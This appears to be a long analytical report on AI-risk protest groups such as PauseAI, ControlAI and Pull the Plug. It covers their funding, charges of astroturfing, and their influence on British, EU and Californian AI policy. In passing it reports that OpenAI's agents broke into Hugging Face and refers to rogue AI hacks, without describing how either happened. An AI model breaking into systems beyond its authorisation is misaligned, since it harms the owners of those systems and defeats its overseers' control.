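Disruptive climate protest makes the protesters unpopular, and of the findings on climate protest, this is the most likely to carry over to AI. Researchers have found the same effect with many causes, on the left and the right, and there is no obvious reason why AI should be an exception. The public will probably dislike groups such as Stop AI even when it shares their fears.

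The benefit to moderates is less certain, because it depends on people knowing that moderate groups exist. Social Change Lab chose the M25 protests partly because Just Stop Oil was famous enough for a poll to detect an effect. About 87% of people had heard of it before the protests began. Friends of the Earth had also campaigned for decades, whereas PauseAI is only three years old. Someone who first hears of the movement through a Stop AI protest involving a padlock and a police report may not know of any moderate group, and may think Stop AI is the whole movement.

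Climate opinion was also hard to shift in either direction because people had been arguing about climate change for so long. Willer and his colleagues think an extreme protest is unlikely to change people's minds about an issue with a long history of moral debate. The danger from superintelligence became a popular subject only recently, so a blockade could probably change views on it more than Just Stop Oil changed views on climate change. The climate results are therefore weak evidence of how large that change would be or whether it would help or harm the cause.

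AI protesters have an advantage in their choice of target because they can block the offices of the people who build the technology instead of blocking motorways and punishing commuters. Laura Thomas-Walters, an Extinction Rebellion activist who co-wrote a review of climate protest research, told Grist that disruption should be aimed at institutions such as banks and corporations. Social Change Lab found no sign of lost support for climate policies after Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots in April 2022, and speculated that this was because the public suffered less.

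Blockades at OpenAI could alienate some employees who are potential allies. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the petition for a slowdown, and Jacob Coxon's resignation brought PauseAI more volunteers than any blockade is known to have done. Climate groups were less at risk of losing support inside oil companies because they had little there.

The evidence therefore supports Fournes in keeping PauseAI itself away from direct action, but it does not show that other groups' blockades must harm the cause. His criticism of them may even help PauseAI. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates gain most when they openly distance themselves from the radicals, as Elmore did when she threw out Stop AI's founders.

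## Who pays for these groups and whether it compromises them

No PauseAI group could give up its largest donor as easily as Holly Elmore could throw Stop AI's founders out of PauseAI. In their 2026 essay, da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI Global had enough money to last until October. Global had been paying all of PauseAI UK's costs and could promise to do so only until the end of June. PauseAI UK still organised the November rally, so it presumably found the money, but a group with such insecure funding has good reason to keep its donors happy.

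### Budgets and main funders

Some amounts in the table are annual budgets, while others are totals raised or grants from a single donor. A dash marks missing information.

| Organisation | Amount and date | Main known funder |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | — | Future of Life Institute |
| PauseAI UK | About £100,000 a year (2026) | PauseAI Global, until June 2026 |
| PauseAI US | $440,000 a year (projection for 2026) | Effective altruists, in part |
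| Pull the Plug | — | An anonymous person who works in the AI industry |
| Center for AI Safety | More than $10.5 million from one funder since November 2022 (as of early 2024) | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving |
| ControlAI | — | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| DAIR | — | MacArthur Foundation, among others |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | — | Nuffield Foundation |
| AI Now Institute | — | — |
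| Public First Action | $80 million raised (June 2026) | Anthropic |

Much of the money behind campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI comes from technology fortunes. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder, according to Goldman. *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (Mickle, 2026) reports that PauseAI's American organisation has some funding from effective altruists. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that the Center for AI Safety's grants came from Open Philanthropy, which has its roots in effective altruism. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who backs Open Philanthropy, also invested in Anthropic.

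The research institutes rely more on older foundations. The Nuffield Foundation created the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the MacArthur Foundation says it supports DAIR, a non-profit.

Pull the Plug's organisers say their donor works in the AI industry, but do not say where. Anonymity may protect the donor's job, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the donor works for a competitor of the companies whose dinners Pull the Plug interrupts.

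### Three ways money can bias a group

Donors can influence which questions a group studies, which remedies it proposes and whom it criticises, often without giving any instructions.

Timnit Gebru's work shows how money affects which questions researchers choose. Google helped pay for her map of South African townships but withdrew approval for the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. A young researcher who watched both would know which subject was safer to study, even if nobody at Google altered a result.

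Public First Action, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, is a good test of whether funding influences the remedies a group proposes. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised that sum by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave another $20 million three weeks later. If nobody else gave anything in those three weeks, Anthropic had supplied 40% of the total.

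Public First Action wants safety standards, transparency, accountability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which Anthropic could accept while continuing to train models. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic's money shaped the group's positions, because Anthropic presumably chose a group that already agreed with it. But Public First Action now stands to lose a lot of money if it starts asking for a pause. Some critics go further and argue that Anthropic wants regulation to hold back competitors.

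*The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026) reports that ControlAI's only publicly named funder, Tallinn, led Anthropic's Series A, an early round of investment. This is a hostile blog post whose writer has already had to correct the claim in its headline, so its findings need caution. If Tallinn wanted to make Anthropic more valuable, funding a campaign to ban superintelligence was an unlikely way to do it. A ban might protect companies that already sell strong models from newcomers, but it would also stop them from building superintelligence, which several of them hope to do.

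A funder's influence is hardest to show when it keeps a group quiet, because an article that nobody wrote leaves no trace. Readers can at least look for groups that criticise their own side. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, the news site that covered the London marches. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* discloses that the Future of Life Institute funds the site's publisher, Tarbell.

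Transformer has nevertheless published unwelcome facts about other groups in this network. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, it criticised Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to political committees while demanding transparency from AI companies. It also reported that about 300 people joined the February march, while Pull the Plug claimed 500. This is good evidence that its reporters can criticise groups with similar aims, though criticising Moskovitz himself would be a harder test.

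In a post that asked effective altruists for donations, Elmore accused them of watching AI like a spectator sport.

### The charge of manufactured protest

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism. Fortune (2025) names Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX exchange.

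Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors matter a great deal, but Sacks's conclusion does not follow. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Mickle cites, 55% of American adults saw AI as a force for harm rather than good. Donors may have helped spread that view, but people had other reasons for it, including job cuts, electricity bills and warnings from AI companies' own leaders.

Wang (2026) makes a more detailed accusation in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper. He argues that effective altruists used the break-in at Hugging Face, the AI employees' petition and Jacob Coxon's resignation to build support for a slowdown. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, gave the petition organisational support, and Wang traces both to effective altruism through their staff or donors.

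Some of these links are weak. For example, Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight, was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. But Hedley worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, after FTX had collapsed in November 2022. Wang does show that organised groups responded quickly to the break-in. PauseAI's leaders openly say a movement should do this after a sudden event, and the quick response does not mean that the employees who signed were insincere.

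A campaign should be called astroturf, meaning a fake grassroots movement, if its supporters would not act without the sponsor's money or if the sponsor uses them to hide its own role. Who founded the campaign matters less, because every campaign needs someone to pay its initial costs.

### Humans First

Humans First began as a project of the Center for AI Safety. Two of the centre's staff registered it in January 2026, and it had separate wings for progressives and conservatives. In March the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel published an article calling it a front for effective altruists. Sacks shared the article in a post viewed more than 21 million times, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

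The Center for AI Safety rejected the charge, writing that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better. But Jeremy Ornstein, one of Humans First's organisers, confirmed to NBC News that the centre had incubated the group and lent it money. A month later Humans First became a purely conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Schachtel's own site, The Dossier, presented this as proof that he had been right.

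Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz and that he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years. Her denial does not rule out indirect support, because the centre had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy before it lent money to Humans First. She later told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid the loan, and she would not say how large it was.

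More than 30 people came to a Humans First protest against a local data centre in New Jersey, despite wildfire smoke and flooding. Those who spoke to Transformer's reporter knew little about the group beyond its name. Even Renee Spaziani, who helped to organise the protest, had not known about Kremer's role in the 6 January rally. She had her own reasons to oppose the data centre, and her neighbours would probably have protested without Humans First.

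Groups with outside funding sometimes shape the arguments of people who were already worried about AI. Michael Grayston, a pastor in Texas, became concerned when a friend's relationship with an AI companion nearly destroyed a marriage. He then hosted a discussion with the leader of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which receives donations from people with ties to effective altruism. He has since spoken at other churches and helped write teaching materials. The alliance probably influenced what he told other pastors.

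### Irreplaceable's paid organisers

Irreplaceable, which called the October walkout, is harder to judge because it says less about its origins. It advertised for organisers at $2,000 a week, each to coordinate about a dozen campuses, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. Irreplaceable planned walkouts at more than 100 colleges, so it would have needed about nine organisers, whose combined pay would be roughly $18,000 a week.

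Ornstein is now a strategist at Irreplaceable and, Protos reports, also works for the Center for AI Safety. The day before Irreplaceable launched, the founder of an AI safety fellowship told effective altruists that the campaign had come from the centre. Irreplaceable may therefore be the progressive organisation that was due to split from Humans First, though no public statement appears to confirm it.

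Irreplaceable calls itself a "people-powered movement" on its website and asks the public for donations, but names no donors. It does not appear to have publicly answered the charge that it is astroturf. Naming its main donors would be the easiest way to answer, because outsiders can't currently tell whether the organisers' pay comes from small donations or one rich person.

The walkout itself looked less donor-driven. By the day of the walkout, organisers expected people at just over 50 locations, about half the number of colleges originally planned. At Florida A&M University, students organising with the civil rights group Dream Defenders talked mainly about AI surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. In Boston, the president of the state teachers' union joined with demands about classrooms, Boston 25 News reported. Partners such as National Nurses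 United had their own members and aims long before Irreplaceable existed.

Irreplaceable therefore fails the disclosure test, but there is little sign that its supporters are fake. Donors to the Center for AI Safety who wanted a protest about extinction got one that was partly about surveillance and schools.

### The same test for critics and companies

DAIR also pays people to take part in its work. The Data Workers' Inquiry paid each worker between €1,750 and €2,450 in total, about what an Irreplaceable organiser earns in a week. Critics of Irreplaceable's wages would have to object to these payments too. The difference is that the MacArthur Foundation openly says it supports DAIR, while Irreplaceable's donors remain unknown.

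Foundations can also bias the industry critics they fund, by supporting work only on the subjects those foundations care about. The Ada Lovelace Institute has at least reached conclusions that were awkward for a funder. Its 2024 study of AI evaluations, funded by a public research programme, found that the tests governments had begun to rely on could not establish safety. The Nuffield Foundation, which also funds the institute, is easier to satisfy because it has no AI product to protect.

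In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety supported Team Human, a publicity campaign in which online creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers called for an international slowdown, and disclosed its support in a press release (Center for AI Safety). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that other AI safety groups have also been recruiting creators. Viewers can still be misled if a creator does not mention the sponsor in the video.

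AI companies' allies have done worse on the same test. Build American AI is a non-profit tied to Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, and does not disclose its donors. A marketing agency working for it offered influencers up to $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*.

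Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, also linked Build American AI to two accounts on X that argued with each other. One mocked people who fear AI. The other posed as a man who had quit his job to warn about it, and once posted a picture of an assault rifle. Johnston runs the Midas Project, so he is not neutral. But if the link is right, the best-documented case of a fake AI protester comes from the industry's side.

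### Campaign money and company money

In 2025 Silicon Valley executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into political committees that favour the industry, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. That sum would fund PauseAI US for more than 200 years at its projected budget. With its $80 million, Public First Action is the regulation campaign best able to match the industry's spending, but it depends on Anthropic, an AI company, for a large part of that money.

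The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group that supports Trump's "America First" politics, reverses the comparison. According to the Washington Examiner, it claims that the effective altruism movement has spent $5.9 billion in six years, or about $1 billion a year. But that total includes lobbying, grants to non-profits and money for left-of-centre political causes, so it is a poor measure of what AI campaigners have to spend.

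These sums don't measure what either side spends on lobbying in the strict sense of direct contact with officials, which American companies report separately. In Britain, ministers disclose their meetings instead, and lgonza counted hundreds with technology companies and their allies, and one with ControlAI.

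## What these groups have changed in British and European policy

None of these groups can outspend the technology companies, but several point to changes that followed their campaigns. Politicians and executives rarely explain why they changed course, and a group that makes enough demands will eventually see one of them met. A claim of influence therefore has to survive four questions:

- Did the group ask for this change before anyone announced it?
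- Could it reach the people who made the decision?
- Did the change follow soon enough to be a response?
- What else could explain it?

The last question usually weakens claims of influence the most. Ministers who already mean to act often meet campaigners first, so a meeting followed by a decision is weak evidence that the campaigners caused it. Better evidence would be a text traceable to the group, or an account from the decision-makers, such as the Information Commissioner's Office's statement about the Citizens' Biometrics Council.

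### The letter to Google DeepMind

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other developers made voluntary promises about testing their models and reporting the results. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving Britain's AI Security Institute access to it. In August, PauseAI published an open letter in which 63 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises. The institute had access to Google's next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before its release in November.

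The timing is consistent with the signatories having influenced Google's decision on access, but they mainly wanted Google to set dates for publishing its safety reports and to name the outside bodies that test each model. PauseAI had no known contact with whoever made the decision, though a company with its AI headquarters in London can't easily ignore 63 legislators.

Google had other reasons to change. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the institute early access to models in 2024, so Google may have been catching up with them. Gemini 3 Pro was more capable than its predecessor, which made outside checks more useful. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had also begun to apply on 2 August 2025, and Google had signed the accompanying code of practice, which calls for independent evaluation of the most capable models. The code does not require British testers, but inviting them adds little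 burden for a company that must arrange outside testing anyway.

The order of events can't show whether the letter made the difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that Google had a 60% chance of granting early access without the letter and an 80% chance with it, and that the letter could not have made Google less willing. Given that Google did grant access, the chance that the letter made the difference is (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 25%. In this example, the letter made access more likely, but Google would probably have granted it anyway.

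Google or the institute could help show whether the letter led to the access by saying when they agreed on it. If they agreed before the letter came out in late August, the letter cannot have been the cause. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK calls the later access notable but does not say that the letter produced it.

The letter's effect in Parliament is easier to see, because several of the MPs who signed it later spoke in a debate that PauseAI had helped organise.

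### Labour's promise of binding AI law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Parker reports that in early December 2025 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that there would be no "big all-encompassing bill". She preferred to look for specific areas that needed rules. Hersey (2025), in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*, notes that the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll showing public support for regulation came out a day later, too late to affect that decision. But ministers had retreated even though the institute had been publishing similar findings for years.

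PauseAI UK proposed and helped to organise a debate on AI safety that month in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber, where MPs discuss a subject without deciding anything. It sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. Miller believes that three MPs, Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam, used its notes. This claim passes most of the test, because PauseAI knows what it wrote and anyone can read what the MPs said. PauseAI influenced the content of the debate, but the government did not change its position.

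Some of PauseAI's other work in Parliament reached very few people. In October 2025, two MPs, one peer and four or five staff members came to its screening of a documentary about a Californian AI bill.

### Amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Mohamed also put forward one of PauseAI's proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres. Lake did not put the amendment forward, though Miller says he stayed in touch. PauseAI then asked several other MPs to add their names to Mohamed's version.

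ControlAI backed a different amendment to the same bill, Alex Sobel's proposal to let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Their operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a shutdown order in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, from John McDonnell on the left of Labour to the Conservative Desmond Swayne.

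The government rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The government has since promised an amendment of its own, committing it to review whether the bill should cover government services. The amendment responds to a weakness that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions exposed in November 2026. Neither PauseAI nor ControlAI is known to have asked for it.

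Lake's case also shows how two groups can each count the same success as their own. He spoke in the Westminster Hall debate, apparently using PauseAI's notes, and later secured the November 2026 Commons debate on advanced AI after signing ControlAI's statement. Both groups had access to him and had asked for roughly what he did. Neither can tell how much he would have done without the other group, or without either.

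### Whose ideas are in the proposed laws?

By December 2026 several texts for regulating AI were in circulation at Westminster. The government had adopted none of them.

| Proposal | Who put it forward | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment on AI emergencies | Sobel, with ControlAI | Let ministers shut down data centres | Rejected by the government |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Sobel, with a text by ControlAI | Ban superintelligence and restrict what could lead to it | No government support |
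| AI Bill | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Ban some uses, set duties according to risk, create a regulator | No government commitment |
| AI Safety and Security Bill | Commons business committee | Create a regulator that could pause training and stop a release | Government reply due in January |
| Manchester Compact | Andy Burnham | Commit G20 countries to four principles | Planned for November 2027 |

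ControlAI's influence is clearest in Sobel's bill, because ControlAI's staff wrote the text. To avoid having to define intelligence, they defined superintelligence by its effects, as an AI system that can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities (quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). This definition makes the bill's purpose easy to explain to a minister, but it is harder for a developer to apply before training a system. The bill therefore also covers "precursors", meaning resources that somebody could use to build such a system. Its second reading was due on 13 November, with little prospect of progress.

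Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*. The committee's September report dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy. But according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, it also proposed prohibiting the development of very powerful AI such as superintelligence, with the details to follow a public consultation. That proposal is unusual for a human rights report, and ControlAI may have influenced it through Sobel, a close ally. But the committee has up to 12 members from both Houses, and some may already have supported a prohibition because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before the report came out.

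In its reply, the government committed to none of the committee's main requests. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that ministers did not promise an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal basis for the AI Security Institute, but said they would keep the existing rules under review.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose members come from three parties, made a stronger proposal on 18 November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, from the lack of any legal power to inspect a model to weak protection for whistleblowers. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. The regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training, block a release and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's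 *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Much of this resembles the regulator that the Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed four months earlier. The committee argued, as Parker had, that people will use AI more readily once they can trust it.

However, other people had given the committee reasons to reach the same conclusions. Former employees of AI companies described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns. Developers said they would never release an unsafe model, but the evidence showed that each company set its own threshold and judged whether it had met it. The committee could well have come up with the idea of a regulator from this evidence alone. It also went beyond the institute's proposal by covering systems still in development, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face incident had exposed. PauseAI and ControlAI have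 long wanted controls at that stage, but the news that summer also gave people reason to want them.

Ministers have also started to argue that campaigners already have what they want. At Labour's autumn conference the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, since it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. Breese reports that John Buyers, a technology lawyer, thought this overstated English law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's claim is still a small sign of the campaigners' influence, because he felt he had to address a subject that he could have ignored a year earlier.

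### Burnham's change of mind

AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham's concerns when he became prime minister in July 2026, according to the Financial Times. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was at a "tipping point". He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked for an international agreement on four principles: people should stay in control of AI systems, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and the technology should benefit the public.

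Burnham did not promise a British AI law, although ETV Bharat describes him as calling for urgent AI regulation. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government asks companies to be transparent and offers them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluations. The legislation it promises is the cyber security bill. A wider agreement, which Burnham calls the Manchester Compact, would come at a G20 summit in November 2027.

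Campaigners may have helped bring about this change. PauseAI had marched to Downing Street nine days earlier, more than 70 MPs and peers had written to Burnham in September, and campaigners could reach people close to him. But he gave other reasons. He read the MPs parts of a letter he had received that weekend from the AI Security Institute, and he said that criminals or others had used AI tools in the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Lynch and Corbett write in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* that more AI-assisted attacks were reported in November than in the previous six months combined.

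The commentator Tom Ough thought Burnham had become "truly exercised" about AI only because of the attack and the letter (The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). Burnham praised Narayan for teaching his colleagues about AI, and admitted that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet.

The letter said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. PauseAI and other campaigners have said much the same since 2023, but Burnham acted when he heard it from his own officials during an emergency. This supports ControlAI's view that politicians need respectable people to cite more than it supports the idea that a crowd outside Downing Street can persuade them.

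AI companies may also have influenced Burnham's principles. He spoke to Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, two days before the hearing. Amodei's November essay had proposed risk assessments, testing, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The prime minister's list includes independent checks but doesn't mention pace, the issue PauseAI cares about most, so he asked for less on that issue than Amodei had. Campaigners and companies now call for disclosure and outside testing so often that nobody can trace Burnham's wording to a single source.

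Protest may have influenced policy more indirectly. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since July. The marches and the letters from MPs presumably contributed to its prominence, alongside Jacob Coxon's resignation and the hacking incidents. A prime minister who knows voters are worried has more reason to respond publicly when something goes wrong, though any prime minister would have had to respond to the attack.

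The companies have meanwhile backed a text that imposes no legal duty on them. On 4 December King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia present. The principles call for developers and the firms that deploy their systems to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights had complained that developers were too free to pass liability on to the deploying firms. Because the principles are voluntary, they would not stop a developer from doing so in its contracts.

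### The citizens' assembly on AI

Burnham's announcements did not include a citizens' assembly, Pull the Plug's main demand. The group planned to discuss the results of an assembly after its march on 5 December, and this may have been the one it had said it would set up itself. No news outlet appears to have reported who ran the assembly, who was selected for it or what it recommended, and no minister appears to have responded to it. A minister could easily dismiss the results until the organisers publish how they chose the members and who briefed them.

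In June 2026, a separate proposal from the University of Edinburgh recommended that the government set up a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly on AI and society. The proposal came out of the Data and AI Exchange, an assembly of people from different sectors designed by Oliver Escobar, a professor of public policy. Its participants were stakeholders, not residents chosen by lot, so the exchange was more a model for deliberation than a test of public opinion. Unlike Pull the Plug, the proposal did not ask ministers to commit in advance to following the new assembly's decisions, which makes it easier for them to accept but also to ignore.

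### Police facial recognition

The Ada Lovelace Institute has worked on biometrics since 2019. In 2022 Matthew Ryder, a lawyer it commissioned, recommended that Parliament pass a law covering all biometric technologies and that the police and others stop using live facial recognition until there were binding rules. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a list of wanted people.

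In December 2025 the government began consulting on a legal framework for the police's use of such tools. This appeared to be what the institute had asked for, and its staff had long-standing contacts with officials, but the government had its own motive. Parker explains that many forces had lacked the confidence to use newer biometric technology without proper rules, which had held back its spread. A framework could therefore lead to more face scanning. Ministers had not accepted Ryder's call for a suspension, and in January 2026 they announced that the number of police vans with live facial recognition would rise from 10 to 50.

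A court ruling may also have prompted the consultation. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had brought the case with the help of Liberty, a civil liberties organisation. Unlike a report, the judgment was binding on the police, and any force that then used the technology without clear rules risked another lawsuit. If the ruling did prompt the consultation, some of the credit belongs to Liberty rather than the institute, though both are part of civil society.

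Not all of the institute's allies agree that Parliament has to act. The Information Commissioner's Office, which had consulted the Citizens' Biometrics Council, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the problems AI poses for privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The committee disagreed. After hearing about systems that recognise people in public places without their consent, it found in September 2026 that the law was "patchy and confused" (Joint Committee on Human Rights). The institute has helped to win the argument that facial recognition should have rules, but it has not won agreement on how strict they should be.

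### What campaigners won in the EU AI Act

Campaigners in Brussels had an advantage over their British colleagues because the European Commission had published a draft law, the AI Act, in April 2021. That November, European Digital Rights (a network of digital rights groups) and more than 100 other organisations issued joint demands. The table compares five of these demands with the draft and the law adopted in 2024.

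| Demand | Commission's draft, 2021 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on live facial recognition in public | Banned for the police, with exceptions | Banned for the police, with exceptions |
| Ban on social scoring by anyone | Banned for public authorities | Banned for companies too |
| Ban on recognising emotions | Allowed, usually with disclosure | Banned at work and in education, with exceptions |
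| Ban on predictive policing | Allowed under strict duties | Banned if it relies only on profiling a person |
| Checks on how a system affects people's rights | No separate duty for users | Required of public bodies and some companies |

Campaigners made progress on four of the five. They also had good access, especially in the European Parliament, which voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. National governments sought and won exceptions for terrorist threats, serious crimes and searches for missing people.

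In June 2021, five months before the coalition's joint statement, the EU's data protection authorities called for bans on facial recognition in public and on most emotion recognition. Left-wing and Green parliamentarians had their own reasons to support such bans. The coalition's contribution was probably to keep these demands on the agenda through two more years of negotiation, when companies and interior ministries were pressing for weaker rules.

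The final law also contains large gaps. It does not apply to systems used only for national security, and border authorities can keep some systems off the public register. A company whose product falls into a high-risk category may decide for itself that the product poses no significant risk, as long as it records its reasons and registers the product.

Groups worried about extinction had a separate aim, which was for the law to cover general-purpose models. The Commission's draft had barely considered these models, and the Future of Life Institute argued from 2021 for including them. The final law covers them and sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same figure that PauseAI used for its proposed pause. The institute had asked early and had staff in Brussels, but once ChatGPT came out in the middle of the negotiations, parliamentarians could hardly have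 left such models out. The institute's work may have mattered more in late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace the binding duties with self-regulation.

### What the Digital Omnibus took away

In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening several digital laws in a package it presented as simplification. Parker warned that the package, which also affected data protection, would be "the greatest reversal of digital rights in a generation". The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the duties for most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

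The delay to the high-risk duties was a defeat for campaigners, who had opposed it. It also postponed one of their gains, the duty to check a system's effects on people's rights, which applies only to high-risk systems. The bans they won in 2024 survived. Bans may be easier to defend because they need little preparation, whereas companies could not comply with the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready. Those standards were late, which gave industry a respectable argument for delay.

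The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nude images, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) explains. Women's organisations and child protection charities had campaigned against such tools for years, so they pass the first part of the test. The timing suggests a more immediate cause. In January 2026 users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and children and posted them on X, and the Commission opened an investigation within weeks. Parliamentarians were already amending the AI Act, so they could respond within months. The ban was also a very small burden on most of the industry, since few large companies wanted to defend such apps, while the delay it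 accompanied saved them a good deal of work.

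## What these groups have changed in American policy

American campaigners have won more at the state and local level than in Washington, where Congress has still not passed a general law on AI. The four questions about influence are also easier to answer for state and local policy, because a group that officially sponsored a state bill can cite its text, and the residents who put a measure on their town's ballot are publicly known.

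### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. Three groups sponsored it: Encode, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way* reports that the bill would have required developers to test their models before release and to include a way to shut them down.

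Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of opposing the bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because of the technology industry's objections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

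Newsom then asked a working group of researchers to recommend an approach, and their report came out in June 2025. That September he signed Wiener's narrower Senate Bill 53, which builds on the report, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety as their co-sponsor.

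| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Required | Large developers must publish one |
| Safety tests before release | Required | Large developers must publish the results of their assessments |
| Means of shutting a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Required | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
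| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | Included, but for fewer employees |
| Public computing cluster | Included | Included |

The sponsors kept most of the disclosure requirements but lost the provisions that would have let outsiders check the disclosures or forced companies to change how they build models. Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to industry lobbying in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, and reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protection. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. SlashGear says that Meta and OpenAI at first lobbied against it, though OpenAI's Jason Kwon denies that his company did.

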